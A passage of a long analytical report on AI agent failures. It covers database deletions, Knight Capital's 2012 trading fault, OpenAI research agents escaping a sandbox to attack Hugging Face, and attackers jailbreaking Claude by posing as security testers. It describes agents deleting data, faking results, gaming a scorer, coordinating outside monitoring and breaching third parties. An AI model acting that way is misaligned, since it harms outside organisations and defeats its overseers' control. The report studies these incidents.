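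TV4 may prefer an explanation that embarrasses its supplier less, but it has publicly backed a specific finding, while Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous. On this evidence, the case doesn't belong in a count of accidents caused by agents. But someone compiling such a count from news reports could easily include it. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, gives TV4's explanation under the headline and then blames an AI agent in the article. Prada also writes that the agent in the PocketOS case deleted the company's code and wiped out the business, neither of which happened.

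The raw footage survived, so Mastiff could edit the season again, but TV4 had to postpone it until 2027. Estimates of the lost work range from weeks of editing (Prada) to a year (Landymore).

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, ordinary software did far more damage than any of these agents. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the incident in detail. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

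Knight's automated system split each customer's order into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the system's eight servers but missed the eighth, and no one checked. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the signal that should have started the new code started the old function instead.

The old function had counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting the function. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it kept trading after filling them. It made about 4 million trades from 212 orders, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

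These figures fit the damage model well. On average, Knight made about 1,480 trades a second and lost about $115 on each. Over 2,700 seconds, that comes to $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. If someone had stopped the system after 30 seconds, the loss at that rate would have been about $5 million.

Knight had chances to respond sooner. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening an hour and a half later, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that referred to the fault. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so they looked for the cause while the system kept trading.

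One of their attempted repairs made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running the old function too.

An automatic limit would have worked much faster. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which, at the average rate they accumulated, would have passed the limit within the first second.

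Knight's mistaken trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, those trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%, so some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in the agency's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access (SEC, 2013).

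### What agents add

Agents are no faster than earlier software. Knight's software made mistakes about three times as fast as Claude Code reportedly deleted files, and it did so 14 years earlier. Fast software with wide permissions and no automatic stop also existed before agents.

Agents can make a wider range of mistakes than a fixed program. Knight's faulty server could only send orders to stock exchanges, because that was all its program did. The PocketOS agent began with a login problem in a test system, searched the computer for a key and used it to delete a live database at another company. Nobody had written or tested that sequence. A law professor lost an entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking an AI to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

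A powerful key is therefore more dangerous on a machine with an agent. A script uses only the keys its programmer gave it. An employee might find a key in an unrelated file, but would probably wonder whether they should use it. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about Railway's system, which had always relied on whoever sent a command having a reason for it. A person who types a command knows why, but an agent acts on its interpretation of the task, which can drift.

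Agents may also continue after an error. Abdelwahab thinks a person who realises their mistake will usually stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may do more damage trying to fix it. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about AI systems that respond to technical faults, warns of the same pattern in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). People can do this too, as Knight's staff did, but the staff had time for only a few attempted repairs in 45 minutes, while an agent could make dozens.

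Finding the cause is also harder. Knight's engineers could eventually identify the server, the old function and the missing counter, and fix them. Crane could only ask the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, which is plausible but doesn't establish the cause. One contributor to a FreeBSD forum thread that shares Crane's title, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, compared calling this a confession to saying "my tarot deck confessed to me". PocketOS can remove the key, but without a known cause it can't fix whatever led the agent to look for one.

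Finally, many more people can now have an accident of this kind. In 2012, only a firm with direct access to the stock exchanges and a team of programmers could lose money the way Knight did, and regulators already had rules for such firms. Today a small company can give an agent control of its whole business in an afternoon. Most such companies have far less to lose than Knight, so the result will probably be many more small accidents rather than more large ones, unless they hold something many others depend on.

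### Fast damage and slow discovery

How quickly an agent does damage is separate from how quickly people discover it. PocketOS lost its data in seconds and noticed within minutes, because a missing database is hard to overlook. Other failures build up gradually while everything appears to work.

In the damage model, slow harm can do as much damage as fast harm if it continues for long enough. An agent that corrupted one file every three minutes would spoil 48,000 files in 100 days, about as many as Claude Code reportedly deleted in 103 seconds. People could stop the slower agent without reacting quickly, but they would first have to notice the damage.

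The slow version can also be harder to repair. Suppose the firm makes a backup every day and keeps each one for 30 days. If someone discovers the problem on day 100, the oldest remaining backup will contain about 33,600 corrupted files. Railway's new 48-hour grace period would have saved PocketOS, but it wouldn't help a customer who didn't notice the data was missing until the third day.

Lemkin alleged that Replit's agent had been hiding bugs by creating fake data and reports before the database was deleted. Fake data and reports are worse than an error message because they remove the signal that would have prompted someone to investigate. Replit's chief executive addressed the deletion in detail, but the published replies don't settle this allegation.

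Nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One had gone undetected for months, according to TechTarget. Anthropic has more expertise in monitoring AI models than almost any of its customers, so ordinary firms probably miss similar incidents too.

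An attacker who uses prompt injection to steal data can finish within seconds, while the data's owner may not discover the theft for weeks, if ever. Even if the owner noticed immediately, they couldn't get the stolen messages back, but they could change passwords and warn the people affected.

A firm that worries only about speed may therefore protect itself against the wrong failure. An emergency off-switch would have helped at Knight, where visible harm continued for 45 minutes, but not at PocketOS, where a single command did all the damage. It also doesn't help with a problem that nobody has noticed.

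### Were missing backups and careless permissions to blame?

Many programmers who read about these accidents blamed the owners rather than the AI. "You are responsible for your system", one reader commented on Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), and others asked why a tool for writing software had access to live data. Contributors to the FreeBSD thread thought that at least the backups should have been inaccessible to the agent. Crane partly agreed, and blamed Railway's design more than the agent.

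A mistake on Railway 11 days before the PocketOS deletion supports them. A customer wrote on Railway's help forum that their database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached in the same place (antjanlaban, *Postgress volume lost*, 2026). The customer tried to fix this by deleting one volume with the same command that the PocketOS agent later used, but picked the one with the live data. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

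That customer and the PocketOS agent each deleted a volume to try to fix a technical fault, and both lost a production database because Railway's system carried out the command immediately. Railway's later notice, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), says the new grace period protects against "a runaway script" as well as an agent. It is unclear whether Railway could have recovered the first customer's data from its off-site copies.

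The television case supports the same conclusion if TV4 is right that a person made an error and the backup failed. The result looked so much like an accident with an agent that news sites around the world reported it as one.

But the customer in April had decided to delete a volume and chose the wrong one, whereas nobody at PocketOS had decided to delete anything, and Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. To see what each circumstance contributed, it helps to change one at a time and ask whether the loss would still have happened.

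| Case | Narrower permissions or automatic limits | A reliable, separate backup | A competent person in place of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No deletion, since the agent couldn't have touched live data | Recovery was possible anyway | Probably no deletion during a freeze |
| PocketOS | No deletion with a key that only managed domains | A short interruption instead of a lost weekend | Probably no deletion, though another customer made a similar mistake |
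| Television series, on TV4's account | Perhaps no deletion | Little or no delay | No difference, since a person caused it |
| Knight Capital | A small loss, with an enforced limit | No help, since the trades involved other people | No runaway trading, since nobody can make 1,480 trades a second |

These are judgements rather than findings, but they suggest the critics are right about how bad the losses were and only partly right about why they happened. In both confirmed agent cases, ordinary precautions would have prevented the deletion or made it easy to reverse, but a competent employee with the same access would probably not have deleted the data.

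The risk from careless security also depends on who has access. Leaving a powerful token in an old file is poor practice, but it may cause no trouble for years if everyone who could find it knows what it is for. An agent makes this habit riskier even if nobody becomes more careless. Many companies have accumulated years of broad permissions and forgotten keys, and they will rarely clean all of them up before installing an agent.

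We can't tell from these cases how often agents cause such losses compared with people. News reports cover the deletions but not the millions of tasks that agents complete without incident, and they seldom cover a person who deletes the wrong volume. In their audit of benchmark runs, Rahman and colleagues found fewer than three unsafe actions per hundred runs, but no one has given human programmers the same tasks and counted their unsafe actions. An agent could cause fewer accidents per task than the average programmer and still cause more in total, because it does many more tasks.

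Backups also protect only against harm that a copy can undo. PocketOS and Lemkin got their data back because a restored record is the same as the original. A backup couldn't recover the $460 million that Knight lost, and it can't take back a payment, recall a leaked file or reverse a break-in at another firm.

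## How did OpenAI's agents come to break into Hugging Face?

The best-documented case of agents breaking into another firm began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software inside a sandbox. Agents running on those models reached the internet, and hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that they were its own.

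### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some of these were impossible by mistake, because the flaw couldn't be used to get the flag.

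Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

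OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline. But the agents could download software through a shared internal service that had an internet connection. In May, during earlier training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Their heavy use made the service fail on 4 July, and OpenAI's repairs erased the messages. On 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents found new ways to send messages and get online.

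The training in May and June may have made this more likely. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The research model could reach both the message board and the internet during this training, so any reward an agent earned by using them would have strengthened the habit of using them. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the test's surroundings became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

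### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board between 8 and 13 July. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read this material, so many of their figures are estimates.

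Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the findings that the agents had worked out within four hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained the flag. But some agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check this too.

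The agents therefore spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate enough to pass a check that didn't exist. They tried to change the scoring process, the records of their own actions and the programs they were supposed to hack. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified results. The falsifications it noticed were small, obvious trials, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

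The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find other runs of ExploitGym that would reveal how the scorer worked. News reports in July gave the simpler explanation that the agents wanted the answers. Booth (2026) also wrote in TIME's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that what they obtained helped them score higher. OpenAI later found that the attack had not improved their scores.

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the public internet and posted them to the message board. By the next day, agents were combining stolen access with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours.

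The agents divided up the work, though they also got in each other's way. One coordinator handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents agreed to give up their own chance of passing so the group could learn about the scorer. METR thinks the group achieved things that single agents of similar ability probably could not have.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and then continued. One stopped because it had no permission to harm a real company, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents wrote this reasoning before they acted, so it is better evidence than the apologies from the Replit and PocketOS agents, though it may still leave out some of what influenced them.

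### What they took

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest list of what the agents reached at Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data, and obtained credentials for the company's private network and messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset.

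Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever the agent sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud services, it asked them to simulate the action instead of carrying it out.

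The intrusion was slower than the accidents at Knight Capital and PocketOS. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from four and a half days, including roughly two and a half days inside its systems, according to an extract quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is fewer than three recovered actions a minute, and most of them failed. But the agents kept trying through a weekend and shared whatever worked. Someone responsible for the agents could have interrupted an attack at that pace if they had known about it.

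### Who noticed first

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access | No effective escalation to security leaders |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to test agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
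| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It cut off the agents' access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face a day later |

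OpenAI discovered the link when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two because of the attack.

The alert on 27 June seems a clearer missed opportunity than the warning in late May, because responders had already identified the test and the message board two weeks before the break-in. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) emphasises the May warning instead. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the failure in July did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. Like the emails that Knight Capital's staff didn't read, these warnings didn't lead the right people to act.

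OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring using what it learned from this attack.

Hugging Face used AI to pick out the intrusion from routine security alerts and to reconstruct what happened. It says the reconstruction took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack records because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to an openly available model on its own computers. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, not yet knowing that another AI company was responsible.

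### Had the agents gone rogue?

Many headlines called the agents "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in an interview for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He said the system did what OpenAI had asked, but cheated to do it.

This explains why the agents remained mainly concerned with passing the test and why they simulated destructive commands. It also fits Greenblatt's report that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even when they falsified records to fool the scorer. It explains less well why some agents abandoned their own tasks to help the group. OpenAI had also asked each agent to hack a particular program in a sandbox, a much narrower request than to get a good score by any means.

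Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, thinks "rogue" fits if it means that the agents went far beyond what OpenAI intended, not that they developed malicious goals. His disagreement with Woodward is therefore mostly about what OpenAI's instructions allowed. In Booth's article, he also treats the case as a warning about losing control of more powerful systems.

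Hobbhahn's reading explains why the attack alarmed people even though the damage was limited. Without OpenAI's knowledge, hundreds of its agents acted together for days against a company it had no intention of attacking. But the loss of control was temporary. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, though it found one remaining copy in use six days later. OpenAI could still switch its agents off, but that ability was less secure than it should have been, because agents had just gained administrator control of one of its own research clusters.

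Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that the one used in the test wasn't truly sealed, because agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. The computer scientist Cal Newport similarly blames OpenAI's sloppiness. He doesn't think an agent went rogue, because such a system is meant to hack.

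Poor security explains why the agents succeeded and why nobody stopped them sooner, but not why they tried to break in. Most software would have stopped with an error message when it couldn't complete its task.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a formula that combines these explanations:

*e* = *a* × *b*

- *e* is the chance that an agent's next attempt has an effect outside its permitted limits.
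- *a* is the chance that the agent attempts something outside those limits.
- *b* is the chance that its surroundings let such an attempt succeed.

If an agent oversteps on one attempt in 1,000, and its surroundings let one in ten of those oversteps succeed, the risk is one in 10,000 per attempt. Halving either rate halves the risk. Woodward and Hobbhahn are arguing about how to describe the agent's overstepping, while Khlaaf is concerned with the surroundings that let it succeed.

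The test's impossible tasks seem to have raised *a*. The 198 tasks that no model had solved were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. In another benchmark that Bouke cites, giving agents a way to abandon an impossible task reduced cheating from 54% to 9%.

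The instructions and software around a model also affect its behavior. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the setup it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. This result is reassuring about OpenAI's products, but it comes from the company's own test, and the agents in July didn't have that setup.

Bouke also reviewed 22 reported incidents and found that in 20 of them the agent's surroundings had allowed it to affect something out of bounds. That supports Khlaaf's emphasis on security, but less strongly than it first appears, because a company is much more likely to report an attempt that succeeded than one its defences blocked.

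OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes it to misalignment, meaning that the models used strategies their developer did not intend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* agrees and regards it as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success too hard. Neither explanation depends on the agents wanting to escape for its own sake.

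### What later reviews found

OpenAI's agents also affected a German programming wiki. In early September, Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reported that they had made more than 15,000 edits to it in May and June, roughly 250 a day. The agents appeared to be using the wiki to coordinate with one another. Nobody noticed until late August. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own, after what Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, described as weeks of silence.

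OpenAI later used the term "agent spam" for posts its models left on other organisations' websites. By 25 September it had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that agents had sent training and test data to outside services. The data included 53 images from ChatGPT users, which agents had posted online. Those users weren't using an agent, so they couldn't have protected themselves by limiting its permissions.

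The next day, Axios published Mills (2026), *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. According to unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of model behavior that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The episodes included escaping sandboxes, creating message boards and hijacking websites. Mills also lists a breach of an Australian government website among OpenAI's recent disclosures.

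The Axios total covers tens of thousands of episodes, including failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the episodes, unlike the Hugging Face attack, are not known to have caused real-world harm. Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even uncommon behaviour produces a large total. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but Anthropic had designed the tasks so that the model couldn't solve them without escaping. The total therefore shows that misbehaviour is common enough to need constant monitoring, but it shows little about how often misbehaviour hurts anyone.

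The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off, though the scale of the attack may have been. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Some people at OpenAI told Axios that they considered the attack a one-off because the company was testing an unreleased model in an unusual way, and it remains the most severe case that OpenAI has found.

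The reviews also found new cases after OpenAI's first attempt to fix the problem. During its two-week training pause in August, OpenAI tested the security of its research systems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Sam Altman gave another reason for slowing down when he told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". In late September, OpenAI announced another pause, this time in training its most capable models, until it was confident it had better safeguards.

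More reports followed. According to *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Wikimedia had discovered the activity itself.

### Harm from agents that nobody had bought

No survey of AI adoption would have counted most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI had not sold them or released their main model. They had spread inside one company, which launched tens of thousands of agents for its July tests. If each agent has a probability *F* of escaping, and the agents are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* agents escapes is:

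1 − (1 − *F*)^*N*

If each of 20,000 agents independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 86%. These numbers are only an illustration, and OpenAI's agents stopped being independent once they could share discoveries. But sharing makes a single escape more serious, because other agents can use the same route.

Internal use of AI agents can harm outsiders because a company's computers are connected, directly or through other services, to everyone else's. OpenAI could list the permissions it had given its agents, but that list didn't include credentials exposed elsewhere on the internet or flaws that nobody had yet found. An agent that can hack may therefore be able to reach much more than its permissions suggest. Working out in advance what an agent can reach is a good precaution at an online shop, but the answer is less reliable at an AI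 developer.

Developers also tend to have their most capable models, and sometimes their least restricted ones, before anyone else does. Customers using GPT-5.6 Sol got filters and standard instructions, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had neither. Fortune describes two earlier cases involving internal models. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos had escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher, though Anthropic had told it to try to escape. In May, OpenAI disclosed that a model had posted test results publicly on GitHub when it was supposed to use an internal chat channel.

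Market pressure does little to prevent this kind of harm, because Hugging Face and the German wiki had not chosen OpenAI's research model and could not cancel it. They also had to do much of the cleanup. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did, so outsiders may not learn whose agent caused such harm.

The case is weaker evidence that competition makes developers careless, because the published investigations don't show that fear of a rival led OpenAI's staff to keep the tests running in June. But competition does give developers a reason to train agents to be persistent, since customers want agents that can finish long, difficult jobs without help. OpenAI had trained its research model to persist, and the model kept going when its tasks were impossible.

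## How do agents speed up deliberate attacks?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, but people also use AI to attack on purpose. An attacker can run their own agents to do work that hackers would otherwise do by hand. They can also hijack someone else's agent, usually by prompt injection, and use the permissions its owner gave it.

An attacker's own agents mainly save labour. Breaking into a company involves a lot of dull work, such as listing its computers, checking each for weaknesses and searching stolen files for anything valuable. Agents can do this overnight and against many companies at once. An attacker who instead hijacks a company's agent can skip the break-in, because that agent is already inside the company's systems and holds working passwords or keys.

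### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

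The hackers got around Claude's safety training by posing as employees of security firms who were testing a client's defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and deciding which data to take. Two examples show how little time this took them:

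| Stage of the attack | Claude's work | Operator's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

At those rates, an operator who only reviewed Claude's work could keep about 18 to 30 such jobs going at once. The real number would be lower, because people also had to set up each attack. Each stage still took hours, which isn't especially fast, so the main saving was in human time.

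Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several security experts doubted the account. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, researcher Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for not publishing indicators of compromise, the digital traces that help other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. When a US senator was alarmed by the news, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported. LeCun meant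 that AI companies were using such fears to get rules that favoured them.

Other objections concerned the technology. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises independent researchers' view that agents couldn't yet complete multi-step tasks without human input and weren't much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. Beaumont wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here".

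The complaint about missing evidence was fair, because outsiders could not check the 80% to 90% figure and Anthropic benefits when people think its models are capable. But the company also had to admit that spies had got past its safeguards. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne thought that, whatever the details of this campaign, it would be foolish for defenders to assume that AI-enabled hacking would stay weak.

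### What attackers did with agents in 2026

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described attacks between December 2025 and August 2026, this time with indicators of compromise. They include the following:

- Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.
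- A lone French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.
- Russian spies had agents check whether security products could detect their malicious software. If so, the agents rewrote it until the products no longer did.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used agents to search network equipment for unknown flaws. One of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

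Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. The company also says people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so an attack can do great harm without much autonomy.

The larger effect may be that agents make more victims worth attacking. If breaking into a small firm would earn a criminal $5,000 and one attempt in 20 succeeds, an attempt is worth $250 on average. A skilled hacker wouldn't spend two days on it if that time is worth $1,000, but an agent that costs $20 to run would make the same attempt profitable. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic likewise says that AI lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the possible gains about the same, so more targets become worth attacking.

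Some attackers don't pay for the AI they use. The French-speaking activist used stolen API keys for a month. These keys give a program access to a paid AI model. The keys' owners got the bill, and the activity appeared to come from them.

Other organisations have since reported similar attacks. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents to attack organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked an AI hacking tool to an attack on an internet provider, in which the intruder planted hidden access on three servers within 13 minutes. Acronis and Microsoft sell security products, but US government agencies have also reported AI-driven attacks.

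### Counting the reports

The most complete public count of attacks involving AI is *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website by Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 attacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or probably did. The list includes both break-ins and frauds, such as faked video calls.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did some of the attack work | Share |
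|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The site classifies 25 attacks across all years as run by AI on its own and 67 as semi-autonomous. In the remaining cases, AI only assisted a person, for instance by writing a phishing email.

Each entry has a grade for the evidence that the attacker used AI:

- "Confirmed" (146 cases) means that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states this and has direct evidence, such as the attacker's prompts.
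- "Strong" (110 cases) means that a credible security firm or agency inferred it from traces, such as code that looks machine-written.
- "Suspected" (33 cases) means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin or second-hand, or comes from the attacker's own boasts.

The site counts published reports because nobody can count the attacks. Many victims never discover an attack, and those who do may not disclose it or may be unable to tell whether the attacker used AI. The total could therefore rise just because more people are looking. Only 57 of the 289 entries have reports from two or more independent publishers, and many of the others depend on one company's account.

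Increased attention probably doesn't explain the whole trend, though. Between 2025 and 2026, reports of AI only assisting a person rose from 67 to 98, while reports of AI doing attack work itself rose sixfold. If increased attention were the only cause, the two should have grown at similar rates. Autonomous attacks are more newsworthy, however, which may account for some of the difference.

The tools have also become easy to get. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) counts 154 free, open-source programs that provide the scaffolding for a hacking agent. Attackers have used 14 of them in real operations, and investigators have tied seven to confirmed breaches.

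### Can AI run an attack alone?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish. AI could do many of the steps, but it couldn't reliably complete a long sequence of them. It ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what it had done and failed to recover from simple errors without human help.

That finding is now out of date. By September, Anthropic had seen groups of agents attack several victims at once, scouting, breaking in and stealing data for hours or days with minimal human input. The intrusion at Hugging Face also lasted for days without anyone directing it, although hundreds of agents took part and most of their recorded actions failed.

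In November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source security-testing program that attackers had been using since at least August. According to Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and people with minimal technical skill could attack several targets at once. Attackers who used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies were still spreading.

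*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, then reported "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached, according to *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026). *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reported that Switzerland, Italy and Germany had issued similar alerts.

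Long attacks still fail, however. University of Texas RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes the full log of an agent that chose its own targets and tried to break into them after a single human prompt. When it got stuck on one product, it looked for others that more organisations used. It failed because the owners had followed ordinary good practice in configuring their systems.

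Anthropic found that people still usually picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. But if this work takes minutes, it hardly limits how many attacks one person can run.

The sceptics' objection in November 2025 that agents couldn't yet complete multi-step tasks without human input is therefore also out of date, but Beaumont's point that the methods weren't new still holds. CISA says the tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the techniques or the weaknesses they exploit, and Anthropic found no attack that depended on an entirely new technique.

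### Hijacking an agent that someone else runs

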